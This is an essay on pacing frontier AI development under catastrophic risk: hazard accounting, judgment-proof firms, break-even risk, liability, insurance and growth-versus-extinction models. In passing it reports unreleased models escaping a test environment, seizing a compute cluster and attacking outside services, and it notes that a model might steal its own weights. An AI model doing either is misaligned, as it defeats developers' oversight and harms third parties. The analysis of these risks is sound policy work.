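# How fast AI developers should increase capability when failure could be catastrophic

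## The decision and why its two errors are unequal

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. It must repeatedly decide whether to take another capability step. A capability step is an increase in what the company's best model can do, usually through a new training run and the company's use of the resulting model. Stronger models earn money and may speed up medicine and science. They may also cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control, which nobody can undo or compensate for. Pacing means choosing how fast capability rises. A company that paces still trains stronger models, but later or in smaller steps.

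If the company increases capability too slowly, it and its customers miss gains they could safely have had. If it goes too fast, it may do harm that far exceeds the value of everything it owns. The company can correct excessive caution later by speeding up, but the harm from going too fast may be irreversible.

This is a practical question in late 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its own successors could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that by the end of November Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*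 that their company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Meanwhile, WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

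### What a developer decides

Frontier AI runs on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity they need. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of a laboratory under pacing rules, Gan (2026) distinguishes three uses of compute, all of which draw on the same chips. A company can run its existing models for customers (inference). It can do capability research, which covers training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. Or it can do safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. In Gan's numerical scenario, a company at full speed uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. The compute that developers use for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so a company that keeps the same shares will advance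 faster and faster.

From outside, release looks like the decision. By the time a company releases a model it has already made at least three others.

The company has decided to train a model. Training sets the model's weights, the long list of numbers that determine how it responds, and so creates a file that can be stolen. Anyone with enough chips can copy and run that file, and the company cannot delete other people's copies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that a stolen copy leaves the developer's control entirely, and that whoever holds it can train the safeguards away. The thief might be an employee or, according to the paper, the model itself. Training is therefore a commitment even for a company that plans to keep the model to itself. Anthropic's stated reasons for its delay fit this view. *Amodei Declares That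 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company mainly wanted time to improve the security around the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how far a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

The developer has also decided to use the model inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is based on the expectation that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, as they usually do already. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, according to Delaney and colleagues, and Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before announcing the model. Internal models often have access to training systems, safety tests and the company's own code. Few outsiders examine them, and staff sometimes run versions without the usual safety filters. The danger also extends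 outside the company. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, count this among the signs that companies already struggle to control new models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat internal use as a separate decision. Both require a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a frontier model or uses one extensively in-house.

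Developers also choose whether to let the model do AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes a growing reliance on highly capable internal models for this work. When AI models do the research that produces stronger AI models, the process is called recursive self-improvement, and it changes how much time a company has for every later decision. In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the frontier crosses the upper half of that range in the last 3 months. These numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured them. Anthropic has begun to treat this choice separately, with an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the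 frontier and using it for capability research.

Release comes last, and most customers gain nothing until then. A developer can take the earlier steps without releasing the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally, because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. A developer therefore has more options than proceeding or stopping, since it can approve training but not release, or internal use but not automated research.

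### State hazard and step hazard

To compare one pace with another, a developer needs a way to add up danger over time. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe within that period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

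State hazard is danger that builds up with each month a model of a given capability is in use. Step hazard is danger that comes from each advance to a stronger model, however slowly the company makes it, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. The distinction appears to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state hazard, because a collision becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them. Training an AI of unknown character is closer to a step hazard.

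Gan writes the two as a sum. Let F be capability and v the pace at which it rises. Before any safety research, the hazard per month is

h(F) + k(F) × v

where h is the state hazard at capability F and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Adding this up over the whole climb from one capability level to another gives

H = ∫ h(F)/v dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

The pace affects only the state term. If a step carries 0.01 of step hazard, and state hazard is 0.002 a month while the company makes it, the total over five months is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Over ten months, the total is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so going slower by itself increases the total hazard. A complete pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use continue to add state hazard.

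This result counts against the view that slowness is safe in itself, so the case for slowing has to rest on what people do with the extra months. In Gan's model, knowledge from safety research accumulates and scales down both kinds of hazard for every later AI model, so a delay helps when the research lowers future danger by more than the waiting adds. Gan adds up the danger until AI reaches a fixed level of capability, not until a fixed date, and the baseline assumes that the danger ends when the company reaches that level. Someone who cares about surviving the next two years, whatever level AI has reached by then, would instead add up the danger over those two years.

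Gan's formula also assumes that the monthly step hazard is proportional to the pace, so speed cancels out of the total. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses a more general form, in which the hazard grows with the pace raised to a power, ζ, and Gan's formula is the case ζ = 1. If ζ is greater than 1, running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running the same experiments one after another, and slowing down reduces the total. At ζ = 2, for example, halving the pace halves the cumulative step hazard. The value that fits AI development is an open question, though a company that launches new models before it has understood the last ones has some reason to suspect a value above 1.

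### What each error costs

If a company waits a year to take a step up in capability that would have gone well, it loses a year's income from the new model, and its customers lose a year's use. The loss cannot exceed what the step was worth, and most of the benefits still come later. In the meantime, the company can use its chips to serve customers or do safety research, and if waiting starts to look like a mistake, it can resume the next month.

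A company that goes too fast may also do little harm. According to Amodei, the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Still worse outcomes count as catastrophes, and after one of those nobody can go back and choose the slower pace.

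Most of what is lost through caution can be recovered later, but not all of it. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and people who die during a delay never get the benefit. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, records the view that concern for people now alive favours speed for this reason. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, which summarises his later work, adds that old, sick and poor people have less to lose from the risk and more to lose from waiting. A company that delays may also lose its lead over less careful rivals. And standing still is not perfectly safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in the December 2025 version of their paper, find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero. Their model covers technology as a whole, so it offers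 little guidance on whether one company should release its next model in March or September, but it does rule out treating zero growth as the safe default.

The two errors are still unequal. The losses from delay build up month by month, and a company that notices them can stop them from growing.

In a hypothetical example, a developer owns assets worth 1 trillion dollars. If its next step goes well, the developer gains 0.2 trillion and everyone else gains 1 trillion. The step also has a 2 percent chance of killing 10 million people, which would be a loss of 100 trillion dollars if each life is valued at 10 million. Waiting a year would halve the risk and reduce the gains by a tenth. These figures were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real company or model.

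| | Go ahead now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gains if all goes well | 1.2 trillion dollars | 1.08 trillion dollars |
| Part the developer keeps | 0.2 trillion | 0.18 trillion |
| Chance of catastrophe | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| Loss in a catastrophe | 100 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Developer's assets before the step | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |

The 2 percent covers both the state hazard and the step hazard for the whole step. The table assumes that the developer's gains shrink in the same proportion as the total gains.

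If the developer waits and the step would have been safe, the world loses $0.12 trillion. At the same dollar value per life, that loss could include up to 12,000 deaths that earlier progress would have prevented. If the developer goes ahead and the catastrophe happens, the loss is more than 800 times as large. The choice also depends on how likely each error is, and going ahead turns out fine 98 times in 100.

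The risk also depends on how carefully developers build and test, which is why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The invented case allows for the effect of care only crudely, by assuming that a year of waiting halves the risk.

### Three meanings of an unbounded loss

People often call the possible loss from going too fast "unbounded". The word covers three different claims, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

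Sometimes "unbounded" means larger than the firm's assets. The hypothetical developer could pay at most 1 trillion dollars towards a loss of 100 trillion, so at least 99 trillion would fall on other people, whatever a court decided. Such a loss is still finite, and it can be reparable. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from a botnet would bankrupt many companies, but governments and insurers could make good most of it over some years. The problem is the company's incentives, because it does not bear most of the loss it risks.

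"Catastrophic" sometimes means irreversible, so that no later gain can repair the loss. For Gan, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. Irreversibility doesn't depend on size. A single death is beyond repair, while a stock market crash can destroy trillions that come back within a few years. Irreversibility removes the chance to learn from the mistake and do better next time.

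The claim that nothing could be worth risking an outcome is much stronger than the claim that nothing could repair it. One can hold that 10 million deaths are beyond repair and still put a finite value on avoiding them, as in the invented developer's figures. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. This compares not building with certainly losing control, so it leaves open what chance of losing control they would accept. Any company that trains frontier models is presumably accepting some chance.

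The mathematical claim is that the loss has no finite expected value. An expected value is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's size times its probability. For example, a step might cause a loss of 1 trillion dollars with probability 1/2, 2 trillion with probability 1/4, 4 trillion with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each loss is finite, but each adds half a trillion dollars to the sum, which therefore grows without limit. An expected-value calculation then rules out the step, whatever its potential gain. It also gives no reason to take precautions. If a developer halved every one of those probabilities, each loss would add a quarter of a trillion dollars instead, but the sum would still be infinite, so by this measure the developer would be no better off than if it had done nothing.

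An expected loss can be infinite only if losses have no ceiling and their probabilities fall too slowly to make up for it. If we count only people now alive, the ceiling is about 80,000 trillion dollars, or 8 billion lives at 10 million dollars each. To remove the ceiling, we would have to count something more, such as future generations with no upper limit on their number, and not everyone who worries about AI would do that. The invented developer could cause an irreversible loss of 100 trillion dollars, a hundred times its assets, but at a probability of 2 percent the expected loss is finite, at 2 trillion dollars.

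## Counting harm the company could never pay for

A catastrophe would cost the world 100 trillion dollars, but the hypothetical developer would lose only the 1 trillion it owns. Whoever evaluates the next increase in capability has to decide which loss to count, and a finance department would naturally count the developer's.

### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm a court might hold it liable for. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how such a firm behaves. Someone who owns 30,000 dollars treats an accident that brings 100,000 dollars of liability the same as one that brings 30,000, because either accident takes everything. A firm with assets A that might cause harm H therefore counts the harm as the smaller of A and H.

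In Shavell's model, the firm chooses a level of care, x, measured by its cost. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the last. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)H, where H is the harm an accident would cause. A firm that cares only about its average result, and whose assets, A, are worth less than H, minimises x + p(x)A. In the invented case H is a hundred times A, so the developer will reject any safety measure that prevents less than $100 of expected harm per dollar spent. Shavell also finds that a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all, and that judgment-proof firms take up dangerous activities too readily. In his example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because it has only $100 million to lose.

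The people who run and own the company may have even less to lose. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but victims cannot pursue them for more. Many employees also hold stock options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. An option pays more the further the share price rises, and pays nothing if the price falls, whether by a tenth or to zero. This payoff, which economists call convex, makes gambling attractive because a wider spread of outcomes raises the possible winnings without adding to the possible loss. Executives also risk their reputations and, in the worst cases, their lives, but their pay pushes them towards the gamble. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume for similar reasons that a developer wants to go further than society would, and recommend a fixed fee with a hard cap on development.

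### The break-even risk

Suppose a step gains G if it goes well and loses L if it ends in catastrophe, which happens with probability p. Its expected value is (1 − p)G − pL. This is zero when

p = G / (G + L),

which is the break-even risk. Below that probability the step is worth taking, compared with never taking it.

Counting only its own gains and losses, the hypothetical developer stands to gain 0.2 trillion dollars or lose 1 trillion, so its break-even risk is 0.2/1.2, or 16.7 percent. Society stands to gain 1.2 trillion or lose 100 trillion, so its break-even risk is 1.2/101.2, or 1.19 percent. Given the same facts about the same model, the developer would accept fourteen times as much risk as society would. A poorer company, with assets of only 0.1 trillion and the same potential gain, would accept a risk of up to 66.7 percent.

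The developer can also wait a year, which halves the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent and cuts the gains by a tenth. On its own books, in trillions of dollars, the choice looks like this:

- going now: 0.98 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.176
- waiting a year: 0.99 × 0.18 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.168

Waiting costs the developer about 18 billion dollars in expected gains and saves it 10 billion in expected losses, so it proceeds now, even if nobody in the company is reckless or misinformed.

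By the same arithmetic, a remedy would have to raise what a catastrophe would cost the developer from 1 trillion dollars to more than 1.78 trillion before the developer would choose to wait. If the cost were more than 17.8 trillion, the developer would not take the step even after waiting.

### An internal price on outside harm

The developer could correct its own accounts by counting harm to other people as a cost, even though it will never have to pay for that harm. This works for harm of any size because it requires no payment or court case.

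But a company that counts all the harm can make the opposite mistake. If the developer counts the full 100 trillion as a loss but only its own 0.2 trillion as a gain, its break-even risk falls to 0.2/100.2, or 0.2 percent. It would then refuse the step even after a year's wait, although at a 1 percent risk the step is just worth taking for society as a whole. The developer has counted everyone's losses but only its own sixth of the gains, since customers and others get the rest.

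It can fix this by counting all the gains as well, or by charging itself for the same fraction of the harm as it keeps of the gains. That fraction is a sixth, so it would charge itself 16.7 trillion of the 100 trillion in harm.

| What the developer counts | Gain (trillion dollars) | Loss (trillion dollars) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own gains and losses | 0.2 | 1 | 16.7 percent |
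| Everyone's gains and losses | 1.2 | 100 | 1.19 percent |
| Its own gains and a sixth of the harm | 0.2 | 16.7 | 1.19 percent |
| Its own gains and all the harm | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 percent |

Some people would defend the 0.2 percent by arguing that a customer's gain never makes up for a bystander's death, since customers choose to buy the product and the 10 million people who might die agreed to nothing. Taken strictly, though, that view also forbids ordinary activities such as commercial flight, which puts people on the ground at a very small risk.

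A more practical weakness is that nobody outside the company enforces an internal price, and the people who want to take the step can understate its risk. With a price of 16.7 trillion, a manager could turn a refusal into an approval by reporting a risk of 1 percent instead of 2. The risk estimate should therefore come from people whose pay doesn't depend on the step.

### Suing before the catastrophe

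The law usually makes companies count harm to others by letting victims sue for compensation. But nobody can sue if everyone is dead. In a lesser catastrophe, the courts may have stopped working, or the company may go bankrupt long before it has paid most of the victims. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in cases like these, where compensation is not feasible.

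His reply is to collect the money earlier. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, when an AI model causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse. In his example, the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion for the first risk and $80 billion for the second, counting only people now alive. The developer would pay for these risks through the accidents that do reach court. July's attack on Hugging Face looks like a natural case for such an award, since it did little damage but showed that the developer had lost control of its models.

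Suppose that, for the invented developer, going now carries a 50 percent chance of a smaller accident of this kind, and that waiting a year halves that chance too. The expected harm beyond the company's own assets is 2 percent of 99 trillion dollars, or 1.98 trillion. To collect all of it through an accident that happens half the time, a court would have to award 3.96 trillion, about four times what the company owns, so punitive damages can also run into the judgment-proof problem. A much smaller award would change the developer's decision, however. Counting only its own gains and losses, the developer does better by 7.8 billion dollars if it goes now, but waiting lowers its chance of paying the award by 25 percentage points. It would therefore wait if it expected an award of just over 31 billion.

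This assumes that the work done during the year prevents small accidents and catastrophes alike. A company might instead spend the year removing embarrassing small failures and leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Weil concedes that liability could give companies a strong incentive to do this. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. To apply that test, a court would need some idea of what causes catastrophe, and experts disagree about that. Weil is not very worried about this, because if some awards are too high and others too low, companies will still expect to pay roughly the right amount. A harder case for him is a model that causes no trouble until it is strong enough to do irreparable harm, because no earlier accident would give anyone grounds to sue.

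US law does not yet work as Weil wants. His summary of the article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that victims must currently prove negligence. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to compensation. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that frontier development should fall under strict liability, as blasting with dynamite does. Whoever does the blasting pays for the harm, however careful they were. Harvard Law School's notice for a February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), still lists strict liability among his proposals, alongside insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Existing AI statutes add little financial pressure. California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, a millionth of what the invented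 developer owns.

Negligence law has one advantage over strict liability here. Shavell shows that even a judgment-proof firm may find due care worth its cost, because a firm that has taken due care owes nothing. If courts treated a year's wait as due care, the invented developer would keep its assets after a catastrophe that followed the wait. Waiting would then be worth 0.178 trillion dollars (0.99 × 0.18), against 0.176 trillion for going now. But the developer would still go now if it saw more than an 11 percent chance that no court would find it negligent, and after a real catastrophe that chance could be far higher.

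Strict liability also raises the cost of insuring against injury for the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that they end up worse off if this increase is more than the extra safety is worth to them.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil defends liability against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see it mainly as a gap-filler until regulators write proper rules. The invented figures partly support both views, because a court award that the company could easily afford can make it wait a year, but only if a smaller accident comes first. Weil also acknowledges in *The Limits of Liability* (2024) that governments are often immune from lawsuits, so liability would do little if the state took over the leading laboratories.

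### Insurance and its limits

A legislature could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Insurance would have to be mandatory because a judgment-proof firm, one that can't pay all the damages it might owe, has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, an injurer has $30,000 and faces a $100,000 liability. If the injurer bought full insurance, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne.

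An insurance premium makes a firm pay now for a loss that may or may not happen later. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks this would matter in AI because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance leads a firm to take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, insurance can make the firm less careful. The utility company in Shavell's example might pay for extra inspections to protect 200 million dollars of its own money, but skip them once a billion-dollar policy covers the damage.

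Insurers also lack the money to cover such a loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a single company can buy at most about 20 billion dollars of cover. All the property and casualty insurers in the United States together hold a surplus of around 1.1 trillion dollars. A 20 billion dollar policy would cover 0.02 percent of the loss in the invented case. At a 2 percent risk, the fair premium would be 400 million dollars. Waiting a year would save the developer only 200 million dollars of that, while giving up 18 billion dollars in expected gains.

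Any benefit would therefore have to come from what insurers demand of a developer, such as inspections and safety standards. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risks. He wants it to encourage one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the companies it covers. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns, since that insurer could hardly act as a check on it. He also doubts that being judgment-proof is the main problem for the largest firms. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a 20 billion dollar claim, and he thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions more. He was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay such a claim, but he used figures from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about 60 billion dollars. Even a firm that could pay 20 billion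 dollars might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, since a loss of 100 trillion dollars would bankrupt any company.

The policies on sale in 2026 leave most of this risk uninsured. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning that general policies neither include nor exclude it and insurers have not priced it. Insurers have begun to write exclusions, and the policies that expressly cover AI are new and inconsistent. Most catastrophes were already excluded. Trout found that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of express AI cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For catastrophes, they look to other arrangements, including a mutual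 insurer for frontier developers and a state guarantee.

### State guarantees and required capital

Nuclear power is the usual model for a state guarantee. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators in the United States are strictly liable for accidents, and three layers of funding cover the damages. Trout and colleagues put the first layer, ordinary insurance, at about 500 million dollars. The operators jointly fund the second, about 13 billion dollars, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The government guarantees the rest.

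A state guarantee helps victims, but by itself it gives the company no reason to be careful, because the company pays nothing towards harm above its own layers. The level of any cap on liability therefore matters a lot. In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout recommends a cap well above what the company could pay. He also suggests that a cap much higher than 200 billion dollars would mostly reduce how much developers do, without making them more careful. These two points conflict for a developer worth 1 trillion dollars. A 200 billion dollar cap would cut its possible loss to a fifth and raise its break-even risk from 16.7 percent to 50 percent. Pacing means doing less, or doing it later, so a regulator might want a higher cap because it would reduce activity. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty with the nuclear model, which is that people may not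 agree on what counts as an AI incident.

The state could also charge for its guarantee in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory fees that rise with a developer's risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including developers. The state would collect the money whether or not courts could still sit after a catastrophe, and it would not have to wait for a smaller accident. Of the outside remedies, this one fits unpayable harm best. But a full fee of 1.98 trillion dollars would be twice what the invented developer owns, and after a year's wait the fee would still be 0.99 trillion. The developer would have to give up the step, as it would under an internal price that charged it for all the harm. A fee one-sixth as large would make going now unprofitable and waiting barely profitable. The result would then depend on whether the 2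 percent risk estimate is right.

A regulator could instead require each developer to put more capital at risk. Requiring enough to cover the full 100 trillion dollars of harm would amount to a ban, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that even ordinary asset requirements can wrongly shut out firms with little money. But the requirement need not cover the whole harm. The invented developer would wait if it stood to lose 1.78 trillion dollars, and making shareholders or a parent company liable could supply the additional 0.78 trillion.

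Investors in catastrophe bonds would put money in a trust and lose it if a defined disaster happened. Trout and colleagues note that these bonds are expensive and supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber-insurance market. The interest investors demanded might indicate how dangerous they thought a developer was, although they would know far less than the developer. It would not reflect the risk of extinction, because an investor who expects to die in the disaster has no reason to ask for more interest.

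### Directors and shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware public-benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This lets a board put an internal price on harm to outsiders without betraying its shareholders. It also makes it easier for a board to defend a precaution like Anthropic's training delay, which Lotz reported did not follow any security incident.

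The duty is a weak constraint, however. Delaware courts defer to informed directors who have no personal interest in the decision, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, not the people a catastrophe would harm. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 percent of the shares, or $20 billion of stock if the company is worth $1 trillion. Once the company lists on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. A listing would therefore let far more people challenge a reckless decision, though many of them might prefer to challenge a cautious one.

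Going public would also change the incentives inside the company. Selling new shares would give the developer more to lose, but another $100 billion would lower the invented developer's break-even risk only from 16.7 to 15.4 percent. Employees could sell their shares more easily, perhaps before any harm came to light. And when the company announced a delay, the share price would show within hours how much investors thought the delay would cost.

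A listed company must tell investors about material risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. That may force a developer to publish more about its dangers, but the damages go to investors, and directors' liability insurance often pays part of them. Investors who hold shares across the whole economy have a better reason to want caution, since a catastrophe would destroy much of what they own elsewhere. They would bear some of the 99 trillion dollars of harm that the developer does not count.

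## Weighing the gains against the chance of catastrophe

If the developer agrees to count everyone's gains and losses as its own, the standard way to weigh them is to pick the option with the highest expected value. Each dollar of benefit and each death counts equally, no matter whom it affects.

For the invented developer's next step, the totals in trillions of dollars are:

- going now: 0.98 × 1.2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.824
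- waiting a year: 0.99 × 1.08 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.069
- never taking the step: 0

Someone who counts the benefits and harms to everyone would therefore wait, while a developer that counts only its own would go now. But the case for taking the step at all is weak, because the net gain of 0.069 trillion dollars is the difference between 1.069 trillion of expected benefit and 1 trillion of expected harm. A slightly smaller benefit or slightly larger harm could make it negative.

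### How the answer moves

The probability matters most. The table assumes that a year's wait halves the risk, whatever the risk was to begin with.

| Risk of going now | Value of going now (trillion dollars) | Value of waiting a year (trillion dollars) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1.099 | 1.029 | Go now |
| 1 percent | 0.188 | 0.575 | Wait |
| 2 percent | −0.824 | 0.069 | Wait |
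| 3 percent | −1.836 | −0.436 | Neither |

Proceeding immediately is best if the risk is below 0.24 percent, and if it is above 2.14 percent, even waiting a year is not enough. The developer's estimate of 2 percent is uncomfortably close to that upper limit, because nobody can estimate the danger of an untrained model precisely enough to distinguish 2 percent from 2.2 percent.

The value placed on a life has a similar effect. At a 2 percent risk, going now is best if a life is valued at less than about $1.07 million, and refusing is best if it is valued at more than about $10.7 million. The example uses $10 million for everyone. One could instead base the value on what each victim would have paid to avoid the danger, but poor people can pay less, so the same catastrophe would count for less in a poor country. Many people would reject the method for that reason alone.

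The example so far considers only one length of delay. If every further year halved the remaining risk and removed a tenth of the remaining gains, the value of the step would rise to 0.467 trillion dollars after two years and peak at 0.661 trillion after four. But if safety research achieved nothing in the second year, a two-year wait would be worth −0.038 trillion, worse than never taking the step. The best length of delay therefore depends on how much the next year of research is likely to reduce the risk, and the previous year's progress is only a rough guide to that.

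Judging each step only by its expected value can also obscure the risk that builds up over many steps. If a developer took a step like this every year, each with a positive expected value and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, it would have a 9.6 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe in ten steps.

### Growth against extinction

The example values every dollar of gain equally. That is reasonable for 1.2 trillion dollars, which is about 150 dollars for each person alive. But some people hope that AI will multiply incomes many times over, and the fifth doubling of someone's income probably does less for them than the first. Jones calculated how much this declining benefit matters in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024).

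In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Consumption ends up at c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). A person's well-being in a year is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1.

Death has a value of zero, and the constant ū gives being alive a higher value. The exponent γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while at γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

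Society does best to run the AI until

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is now about 6. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar.

Jones generously assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. Society should then run the AI until v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer.

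| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not run the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how much the conclusion depends on the yearly risk.

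The acceptable risk falls so sharply because, when γ is above 1, well-being can't rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume. If we set today's consumption at 1, then at γ = 2 the formula becomes u = 7 − 1/c. Life today scores 6, and life with infinite wealth scores 7. Nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for that improvement, since a six-in-seven chance of scoring 7 is worth exactly 6. In Jones's fuller model, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver half of that improvement without AI, so the acceptable risk halves to 7.1 percent. This is a strong argument against the view that the benefits of AI are so vast that they justify almost any gamble. If γ is 1 or less, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing, and economists mostly work with values above 1.

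In the fuller model, society takes a single gamble when it adopts AI, and the reward may include longer lives as well as faster growth. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the largest risks of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
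|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 57.2 percent | 93.4 percent | 95.1 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30.4 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.9 percent |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction because their benefit isn't capped the way well-being from consumption is. Someone who accepts a risk of extinction to halve the ordinary death rate is trading one chance of dying for another. At γ = 2, longer lives raise the acceptable risk almost sixfold, while going from 10 percent growth to infinite wealth raises it by less than 50 percent.

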